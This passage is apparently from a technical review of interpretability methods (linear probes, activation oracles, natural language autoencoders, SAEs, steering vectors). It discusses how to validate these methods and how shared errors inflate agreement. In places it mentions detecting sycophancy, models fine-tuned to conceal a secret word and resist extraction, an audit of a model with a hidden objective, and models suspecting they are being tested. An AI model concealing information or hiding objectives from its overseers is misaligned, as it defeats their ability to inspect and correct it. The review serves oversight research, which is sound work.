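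The oracle's AUROC of 0.60 is also imprecise. If each of the 20 prompts contributed one response, guessing would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so 0.60 would be within one standard deviation of chance.

Even a probe that scored well on new prompts might have been detecting which answer the reasoning favoured, rather than sycophancy. The model consistently answered A without the hint and B with it, so the labels "ordinary" and "sycophantic" coincided with the two answers.

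*Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that the oracle's poor result was largely a calibration problem. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, which keeps their accuracy near chance even when the gap between the logits for the two answers contains a strong signal. On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration can explain the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUROC from the oracle's final answers, because nearly every pair of examples would then have been a tie, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. The 0.83 also doesn't show that the oracle beats the probe's 0.77, because the two scores come from different tests.

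Another difference is that the probe was trained on labels for the task, while the oracle had to apply general training to a new question. A fairer comparison trains both on the labels. The same paper did this for a set of tasks on models' written reasoning and found that narrowly trained oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. It gives no scores for these runs, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

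If a probe and a decoder perform equally well on a question that has labels and comes up often, the probe is the better choice because it needs only a weighted sum. An oracle has to run a language model once for every token of its answer, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation. Decoders are more attractive for questions that have no labels or that nobody has thought to ask, but probes need labels, so they can't be used for comparison there.

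### The probe as a check that information is present

Dingeto used a probe to check that the facts an NLA got wrong were present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used probes for the same purpose in a study of the word game Taboo.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one secret word each: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, and strict copies learned to refuse attempts to extract it. With two mixtures of training data, this made four copies per word and 20 in all. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies. They expected an oracle trained on a particular copy to become a specialist in reading it. For cooperative copies trained only on Taboo data, the reverse happened:

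| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Linear probes seemed to confirm that the word could be read from the activations. A probe classified the average activation over a response into one of six labels, the five words or the original model. Its accuracy was above 98% for every type of prompt and at all three layers, compared with 17% for guessing.

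Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probe may have recognized the fine-tuned copy rather than the word. They assigned individual examples to the training and test sets, so activations from the same copies appeared in both. Suppose fine-tuning shifts all of a copy's activations by a fixed vector unrelated to its secret. A probe could learn which four shifts go with "leaf" and which four with "moon", and classify the test examples perfectly even though the activations contain no trace of either word. This is a serious possibility because the probe scored above 98% even when the copies were answering unrelated questions, such as what 15 times 27 is.

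A stricter test would hold out whole copies. Bersia and Gaintseva came close by training probes on one kind of copy, such as cooperative ones, and testing them on another, such as strict ones. They report that the probes transferred across many combinations, which a shift unique to one copy can't explain. But copies with the same word shared much of their training data, so they may also have shared a signature of that data.

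The original oracle gives better evidence than the probe that the word was present. It had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned copy, and it had to produce the word, whereas the probe only had to choose a label. It still did well when the researchers replaced the copy's response with a neutral phrase such as "I understand", so it didn't depend on hints in the response. We could therefore conclude that the specialist oracles missed readable information even without the probe.

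Probes also helped to locate the failure inside the oracles. When cooperative copies gave hints about "leaf", the logit lens ranked that word third in the final layer of the original oracle but 8,788th in the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy. Yet probes on that layer identified the secret word with 94% accuracy in the first oracle and 93% in the second. As before, these probes are weakened by having examples from the same copies in both training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva found independent support by removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the probability of the secret word.

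One plausible cause is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word, which left a constant trace in its training activations but was never part of a right answer. In line with this, when oracles trained on a "leaf" copy read a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", they gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

### Right answers from the wrong source

A presence check can expose an omission by the decoder, but it is much less useful when the decoder gives the right answer, because that answer may not have come from the target model's own processing. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but has not combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could draw that conclusion itself. A linear probe is less able to make such inferences, though it can still combine several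 clues in a weighted sum.

An oracle may not need the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the Tiananmen protests. An oracle made from Qwen has the same knowledge in its weights. It detected censorship in five of nine answers with the activations and in seven of nine without them. Fine-tuning the oracle seems to have loosened the model's censorship, which would explain why it could answer without the activations.

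Another shortcut is to answer from reconstructed text, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. Oracles are trained heavily on this, since most of their training examples require them to produce surrounding text. In one experiment, the researchers edited a model's reasoning to change why it reconsidered, but left the examined tokens the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight of 15 cases, and in all eight it restated a word from just before those tokens.

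Another experiment used problems that lacked a key fact. The researchers inserted neutral phrases, word for word, from the model's reasoning about the complete version. If the oracle could detect the model's confusion, its verdicts on the two versions should have differed, but they matched in 53 of 54 cases. A probe could help explain this result. If it could tell from these activations whether new problems were complete, the oracle was at fault. Otherwise, the phrases may have been poor places to look for the confusion.

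Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier decoders against models that saw only text. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. LIT fine-tunes a decoder on questions about activations, much like an oracle, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any training. The tasks asked for simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The text-only baseline was the same model with the original prompt and the question. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

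| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The decoders did use the activations, because they had no other access to the prompt. But if a model can solve a benchmark equally well from the text, the benchmark can't show that a decoder has found anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. That Llama model's average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. Reconstructing the prompt could therefore fully explain LIT's score.

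Li and colleagues tested whether the decoders' answers come from the target model's knowledge or their own by training target models on facts about invented people. In one dataset, a person's name suggested their nationality and tastes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. When they shuffled the attributes among the names, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, although the target model had learned the shuffled facts. With made-up names and attributes, both decoders scored zero on every question.

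The next experiment included a probe. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the decoder as well as the target, and trained a logistic probe on the target's activations. They then repeated the decoder test with a target that had never learned the facts. Averaged over six attributes, the accuracies were:

| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
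| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Logistic probe | 0.25 | not reported |

LIT and the probe score almost the same in the first column, but that comparison is misleading without the second. Both decoders did about as well when the target provided no useful information, so their answers probably came from their own weights or from guessing. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would get at least a tenth right. Patchscopes also has an advantage because it produces many outputs and is scored as correct if any of them contains the answer. The probe's low score makes it a weak test here of whether the information is present.

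NLAs have beaten a text-only baseline in one test. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essayist. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't readily report from the text. That information might come from an inference Qwen made but didn't state, or from one the verbalizer learned to make. The result also depends on how capable the model reading the text is, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

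Changing the NLA's design and training it for longer barely improved its scores on bloggers' ages, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age. A probe trained on the labelled posts could test this directly. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several techniques that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

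An NLA's reconstruction score doesn't rule out text inversion either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for full NLAs. So a verbalizer that mostly quoted recent words could earn much of the available reward.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends two standard checks: using tasks where text inversion can't help, and running the decoder without activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a task of the first kind in its benchmark, AObench. The task gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in meaningful ways. Predictive Concept Decoders, a 2025 design, instead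 restrict the decoder by passing the activation through a sparse layer of learned concepts before a language model answers. This ties the answer more closely to what that layer detected.

### Invented details

Decoder descriptions also contain false claims, and a probe can check only claims that someone has labels for. An NLA's description of one activation may mention the genre, a person, a quotation and the next word. Checking all four would take a separate labelled dataset and probe for each.

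In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four published NLAs into individual claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. This measure is strict, and it doesn't test whether a claim correctly describes the model's internal processing. Even so, a separate language model could use the same descriptions to classify properties such as topic, sentiment and tense with 79% to 86% accuracy. Labels for these properties are easy to obtain, so probes for them are too. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached 79% on classification although 93% of its claims failed the check, so a description could agree fairly well with a set of probes even when the text supports few of its claims.

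Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But Lek and colleagues, who trained NLAs for three open models, found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can ignore true information. If activations and reconstructions all have length 1, the lowest average loss for the activations that share a description z is

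2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of those activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two, but the first two still average to zero, so the loss stays at 2 and the description earns no extra reward. A linear probe would miss the distinction too, because no weighted sum separates the horizontal pair from the vertical pair. Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

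### What the NLA study used instead of probes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on other checks, including whether the sparse autoencoder features active on an activation supported the claims in its description. They found generally strong agreement, but caution that it is hard to measure precisely because descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture.

Because of this difference in detail, agreement with SAE features is better evidence for the theme of a description than for its specific claims. An NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. A feature for Korean history would be consistent with that claim, so it couldn't reveal the error. This helps explain why the study found both strong agreement with features and a substantial rate of false claims.

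The study also found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true.

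The researchers also tested descriptions by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. They gathered further evidence from training data, an audit of a model with a hidden objective, and experiments on whether models suspect they are being tested. They note that linear probes might also detect such suspicion when it is unspoken, but report no comparison with probes.

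### Naming a known vector

Another way to test a decoder is to give it a vector built from labelled texts and check whether its output identifies the labelled concept. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) did this for 334 concepts from AxBench. Each vector was the difference between Qwen3.6-27B's mean activations on 48 texts that expressed the concept and 48 that didn't. A language model read up to eight outputs from each decoder and chose the concept from ten descriptions, so chance accuracy was 10%.

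The study introduces MAEM, a decoder that writes example texts instead of descriptions. Its training rewards texts whose activations have a high cosine similarity with a given vector. Anyone can check an example by running it through the original model. The other methods were an NLA; the J-lens, which turns a vector into a ranked list of tokens; and a search through 10 million tokens of web text for passages that best matched the vector.

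| Source of the eight outputs | Concept identified |
|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% |
| NLA | 92.8% |
| J-lens | 85.3% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% |
| New texts that express the concept | 99.4% |
| Untrained copy of the model | 19.5% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% |

MAEM and the NLA performed about equally well, and both were significantly better than the J-lens and the corpus search. The low scores in the last two rows show that the judge needed informative outputs about the right vector. Text inversion is also less of a concern here because the vector is an average over many texts, so a decoder has no single source passage to reconstruct.

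The test is easier than reading an ordinary activation, which contains many things at once, because averaging cancels most of what varies between texts and leaves one dominant concept. Jakkli and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their oracle did poorly on sycophancy but detected a pirate-themed steering vector at a strength too low to change the model's text visibly. The ten-option format also hides some errors. If the positive texts for a concept were also more formal, a decoder that mentioned both the concept and formality would still lead the judge to the right choice. The test would miss both the flaw in the vector and the fact that the decoder had reported it.

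## What agreement with a probe shows when assumptions are shared

If a new method and a probe both depend on the same false assumption, they can agree by making the same mistakes. Researchers who use that agreement to confirm the new method run the same risk as in the ten-option test of decoders.

### Which assumptions the methods share

An ordinary linear probe depends on four assumptions or choices. Its score is a weighted sum, so it assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction. People choose the labels. The labelled texts form a contrast, such as harmful against harmless requests, and anything else that differs between the two groups can influence the weights. Finally, the activations come from one layer, and usually from one token position or an average over positions. The newer methods share some of these:

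| In an ordinary probe | SAE latents | Mean-difference steering vector | Activation decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum reveals the concept | Each latent is a weighted sum with a cutoff, and several can combine | One fixed vector shifts the concept in every context | No such limit, since the decoder is non-linear |
| People choose the labels | Not in training, but often when researchers select latents | Yes | For part of an oracle's training |
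| One contrast dataset | Only when researchers use it to select latents | Yes, often the probe's own | Only if researchers fine-tune the decoder on it |
| One layer and position | One layer, any token | One layer, but researchers may add the vector at many tokens | One or more activations |

Steering vectors share the most assumptions with probes. A steering vector computed as a mean difference from a probe's training texts differs from the best linear detector only because it isn't corrected for covariance. Natural language autoencoders share the fewest assumptions with probes, although their initial training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 may pass on that model's guesses about what an activation contains.

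### Evidence for and against linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which this holds for every feature a network uses, from a weak form, in which it holds for some. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute because it allows exceptions. The weak form also gives little support to any particular probe, since the existence of a direction for sentiment doesn't imply that there is one for deception.

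Experiments have found directions for many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude and longitude of places. One reason may be that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily manipulate a feature that lies along a direction. Training data also seem to matter. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B captured relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but failed for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues also note that it is unexplained why probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers when the theory mostly covers a model's last layer.

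The known exceptions have recognizable shapes. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. Numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in GPT-J and two other models. A GRU, an older type of network, stores token positions in a concentric pattern. A probe can still work on some of these shapes. For example, it can tell Saturday from the other six days, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest. But no single direction gives the position in the week, and steering far along any direction moves the activation off the circle. Braun concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture of current language models, but that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

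Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain the success of linear methods by the architecture. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream through purely linear maps. These include the output layer, which turns the last activation into token scores, and the circuit in each attention head that determines what the head copies. Suppose such a part reads a feature as w·h. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, then

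w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. The information that matters for the feature therefore lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

The theorem can't show that every concept a model uses is linear, because its definition of a feature already includes linear decodability. The predicted token is automatically linearly decodable at the last layer, since the output layer is itself a set of linear classifiers. Saurez and colleagues also note that the result may not cover features that work through non-linear gating, such as the circuit that determines which positions an attention head attends to.

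Their experiment shows how a linear probe can miss information that a model uses. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the linear output layer with a small non-linear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model instead arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. Ordinary language models keep the linear output layer, but the non-linear block in each of their layers could in principle use information that a linear probe misses.

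A model can also store a feature linearly in a form that a linear probe can't read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation, where an activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation recovers a feature's value. It finds a quantitative gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can achieve. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the first condition as

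h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

where the vectors a₁ to a_M are fixed, the strengths z₁ to z_M are never negative, and only a few of them are above zero for any given text. An SAE's decoder has almost the same form, so SAEs assume linear representation, whereas probes need linear accessibility.

### A concept that two latents detect and a probe misses

Suppose an activation is a single number x that can be −2, 0 or 2. A concept is present at −2 and 2, which are equally common, and absent at 0. The concept could be whether a review expresses a strong opinion, if the model stored sentiment on a single scale from negative to positive.

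| x | Concept | Probe score with weight 1 | Latent max(0, x − 1) | Latent max(0, −x − 1) | Sum of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Present | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Present | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe ranks the positive examples at 2 above the negatives and those at −2 below them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Reversing the sign of the weight gives the same AUROC, as does a weight of zero, which ties every pair. The sum of the two latents separates the classes perfectly. Either latent alone reaches 0.75, since it scores the positive example higher in half the pairs and ties in the other half. With decoder weights of 2 and −2, the latents also reconstruct x exactly, so x satisfies the sparse linear model even though the probe fails.

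The mean difference is zero because both classes average zero. A researcher who compared only the probe and the steering vector would see that they agree and conclude that the activation doesn't contain the concept. If a decoder correctly reported the concept, checking it against the probe would mark that report as wrong. The SAE avoids this error because its cutoff lets each latent respond to only one end of the scale, whereas a linear score that rises toward one end must fall toward the other.

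### How agreement depends on shared errors

The value of agreement depends on how much two methods' errors overlap. Suppose that on a yes/no task one method is right with probability a and the other with probability b. Let c be the covariance of their being right, which is positive if they tend to be right on the same questions. Then

P(both right) = ab + c

P(both wrong) = 1 − a − b + (ab + c) = (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

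With only two possible answers, two wrong methods give the same answer, so they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c

For two methods that are each right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Relation between the errors | c | Agreement | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 82% | 98.8% |
| One method copies the other half the time | 0.045 | 91% | 94.0% |
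| Identical | 0.09 | 100% | 90.0% |

If the accuracies of the probe and the second method are fixed, higher agreement makes each agreed answer less likely to be correct. When their errors are identical, the second method adds no evidence. If the accuracies are unknown, high agreement could reflect either accuracy or shared errors. Two methods agree 98% of the time if they are independent and 99% accurate, but also if they are 90% accurate and their errors have a covariance of 0.08.

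A probe used as the reference can also misrank methods that are neither perfect nor copies of it. If the probe is right 90% of the time, a method that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the probe's, agrees with it 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. A method that is right 80% of the time, but makes all of the probe's errors plus some of its own, agrees with it 90% of the time.

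The same pattern appears when one language model grades the answers of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used accurate models as judges and treated each judge's own answers as correct. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, and to underrate more accurate ones.

With true labels for even a sample of the data, researchers can measure the overlap. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used to compare image classifiers with people, is

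κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected from independent errors) / (1 − agreement expected from independent errors)

where agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. For the middle row of the table, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the probability that one copies the other, which is one half in this row.

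The measure is harder to interpret when the two methods differ in accuracy. A 95% accurate method and a 90% accurate method can be right or wrong together at most 95% of the time, so κ can't exceed (0.95 − 0.86)/0.14 = 0.64. If one method is perfect and the other isn't, κ is zero however accurate the other is. Klein and colleagues also found that estimates are noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even after 400 trials. A few hundred examples may therefore be too few to show whether an SAE or a decoder shares more errors with a probe.

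Shared errors also weaken a consensus of many methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which came to about 3.5. By the same formula, five interpretability methods with an average error correlation of 0.5 would be worth only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent ones.

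Three leading models used as judges came from different companies, but their errors weren't independent. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker judges to a larger group of leading models roughly doubled its effective size. But the mixed group's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% of the three leading models, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

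Methods can make correlated errors without sharing a flawed assumption, because some examples are hard for any method and some have wrong labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label, when independent errors would have produced far fewer than one. The paper notes that differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the weaker judges' errors, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

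### Agreement between similar and dissimilar methods

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed that agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that the measurement is repeatable. Evidence of validity, meaning that the methods measure the intended trait, requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most pairs of methods fall between these extremes.

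By this standard, agreement between a logistic probe and a mean difference computed from the same texts is close to reliability, while agreement between a probe and a decoder that was never trained on the probe's labels is closer to validity. Agreement between a probe and an SAE latent falls in between, and it is closer to reliability if researchers chose the latent using the probe's training examples.

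Campbell and Fiske also required that a measure not agree too closely with measures of other traits. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same children's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected something about the rating method, such as a general impression of each child, much more than they reflected courtesy.

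Interpretability researchers could apply this check by measuring at least two concepts with at least two methods. Suppose a probe for harmful intent correlates at 0.60 with a decoder's answers about harmful intent and at 0.55 with its answers about profanity. Only the difference of 0.05 is evidence of anything specific to harmful intent. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of evidence relative validity and thought it was perhaps the most researchers could hope for when methods are not fully independent.

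Saurez and colleagues ran a check of this kind by comparing a class name, such as "France", with sentences that described a country without naming it. In 86 to 98% of attention heads across four datasets, the name's activation was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. Their argument from agreement is weaker. They classified such descriptions in three ways: with the class names' activations, with a linear transformation learned from those names, and with SAE latents. On animals in Llama 3 8B, the best head for each method reached 84%, 94% and 92%. They present this as converging evidence from independent approaches that concepts have fixed directions. But all three approaches use attention-head outputs from the same model and take the dot product of a description's activation with a vector for each class. Their agreement is good evidence that such comparisons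 work on these tasks, but little evidence about whether a non-linear account of the activations would fit better.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original method relies on raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error, and that its 1959 guidelines include no significance tests. Their extension estimates correlations between the underlying traits from several indicators of each, then tests the guidelines statistically. For probes, the indicators would be several independently written datasets for each concept.

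### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers often have to judge a new test against an older one that makes mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a worked example. Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid, detects only about half of the cases but gives no false positives. In the example, one patient in five has typhoid, and the new test detects 80% of cases (its sensitivity) and is negative for 90% of people without the disease (its specificity).

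If the errors are independent, the new test has an apparent sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 82.2%. The specificity looks too low because the new test correctly detects cases that blood culture missed, and these count as false alarms in the comparison. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, the apparent figures can rise to 96% and 84%, even though the new test is no more accurate.

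Shared errors don't always flatter a test. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors*, found that the bias can go either way depending on how common the disease is. Suppose the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors have a covariance of 0.05 among both the sick and the healthy. The apparent sensitivity is then

[p(0.64 + 0.05) + (1 − p)(0.04 + 0.05)] / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

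where p is the share of people with the disease. If p is 80%, the apparent sensitivity is 84%, slightly too high. If p is 5%, it is only 52%, because most of the reference's positives are false alarms, and the new test correctly rejects just over half of those. The same would happen with a probe used as the reference for a rare behaviour, such as a request for help with a cyberattack among ordinary traffic. A new detector could appear to miss half the cases while actually catching 80% of them.

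Statisticians have developed corrections for imperfect references, but these need information about the errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods in simulations and found that all performed poorly when the test and the reference had correlated errors, which they were not designed to handle. A researcher who corrects for a probe's known error rate, but assumes its errors are independent of the newer method's, would have the same problem if that method was trained on the probe's dataset.

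### The same labels, opposing directions

The choice of contrast dataset can determine what a probe and a steering vector learn, even when the labels are correct. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied directions that researchers usually interpret as correctness, social bias or safety. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass as their total probability under the model. If half of a model's solutions to a problem end in 12, the basin for 12 has a mass of 0.5. They hypothesize that these directions mainly track mass, or roughly which answer the model prefers, and track correctness only to the extent that the model prefers correct answers.

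To separate the two, Yu and colleagues built two training sets of paired correct and wrong answers. In the "align" set, the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and in the "conflict" set it strongly preferred the wrong one. They labelled the correct answer as positive in both sets. They then tested the probes on the same new questions, using four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families and three multiple-choice datasets. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The align probes beat the baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the conflict probes fell below it in all 12. Falling below the baseline isn't always a full reversal, since a score can be below the baseline and still above chance.

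Steering vectors showed a similar dependence. The researchers computed a vector for each set by averaging the difference between correct and wrong answers over 80 pairs. In a two-dimensional projection, the align and conflict vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The projection may exaggerate the opposition, because it kept only the two dimensions in which the combined data varied most. In a separate behavioural test that avoids this problem, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers gave a larger boost to whichever answer Gemma-3-4B already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

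Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, using the one the model preferred as the positive example. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. This is strong evidence that a probe can score well on correctness by tracking the model's preferences.

The effect was weaker for free-form reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a probe for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose a correct solution for 78.7% of problems after align training and 70.7% after conflict training. A probe that had only learned to favour unpopular answers should have done much worse after conflict training. The probe may therefore have learned something about correctness as well, but the test set had only 188 problems, and the score also depends on how many of the 128 sampled solutions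 to each problem were correct.

These results give an example of fully shared errors. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to 90% of yes/no questions, and both a probe and an SAE latent track its preference. Each is right 90% of the time and they agree on every question, so c is 0.09. Both are wrong on exactly the questions the model gets wrong, where a detector of false answers would be most useful. A decoder that tracked the truth with 95% accuracy, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with each of them 86% of the time and, judged by agreement, look like the worst of the three.

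### When shared assumptions do little harm

If a concept is a direction at the chosen layer, assuming so causes no errors in a linear probe or in a method judged against it. Researchers can test this assumption by training a small neural network on the same labels. In the three-value example, the network would detect the concept perfectly where the linear probe fails. If the network does no better than the linear probe on new texts, the linear assumption is probably harmless for that concept. If it does better, researchers need a control task to check whether the improvement comes from memorization. Lee and colleagues note that researchers can't rule out stronger results from non-linear methods without trying them.

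Shared assumptions also matter less when the correct answers come from a source independent of both methods. When a probe is used as a baseline, it would score low on a non-linear concept. The dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar harmful requests is good evidence that a linear score was enough for that task, though other concepts may differ.

Labels are independent only of assumptions that weren't used to build the test set. If the model prefers the right answer on every test question, a method that tracks preference and a method that tracks correctness both score 100%. More questions of the same kind wouldn't separate the two methods, but a few on which the model prefers the wrong answer would.

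A weaker form of the defence is that a flawed probe may still rank methods correctly, because its errors affect every candidate. This holds if the candidates share the probe's errors to the same degree, as two SAEs of similar design might. It is less safe when comparing a steering vector from the probe's own dataset with a decoder trained on different data, since the steering vector is likely to share more of the probe's errors.

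## Tests that do not take a probe as the right answer

If the right answers don't come from a probe, a method can't score better by sharing the probe's errors. To get such answers, researchers build artificial activations from features they chose, swap part of an activation and check whether the model's output changes as predicted, train a model to learn a particular fact, or change a model's situation in a way that should raise or lower a state they can't observe. Each approach makes its own assumptions, and several still rely on the linear assumption.

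### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations, as *SynthSAEBench* does, to compare an SAE's dictionary with the true one. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, each with a random positive strength. They gave every SAE the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if the decoder direction of some latent closely matched it.

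When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active on every activation, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other designs still reconstructed the activations well, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed their failure.

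In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages give a feature that appears three times in a million activations the same weight as one that appears in 6% of them. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE with low recovery could therefore describe much of a typical activation correctly, but it would still be inadequate for researchers looking for something rare.

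The artificial data represent features linearly, as SAEs assume, so failing this test is stronger evidence against an SAE than passing it is in its favour. The test can't show how an SAE would handle days of the week arranged on a circle. The features also occur independently, unlike concepts in text, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the features harder to recover.

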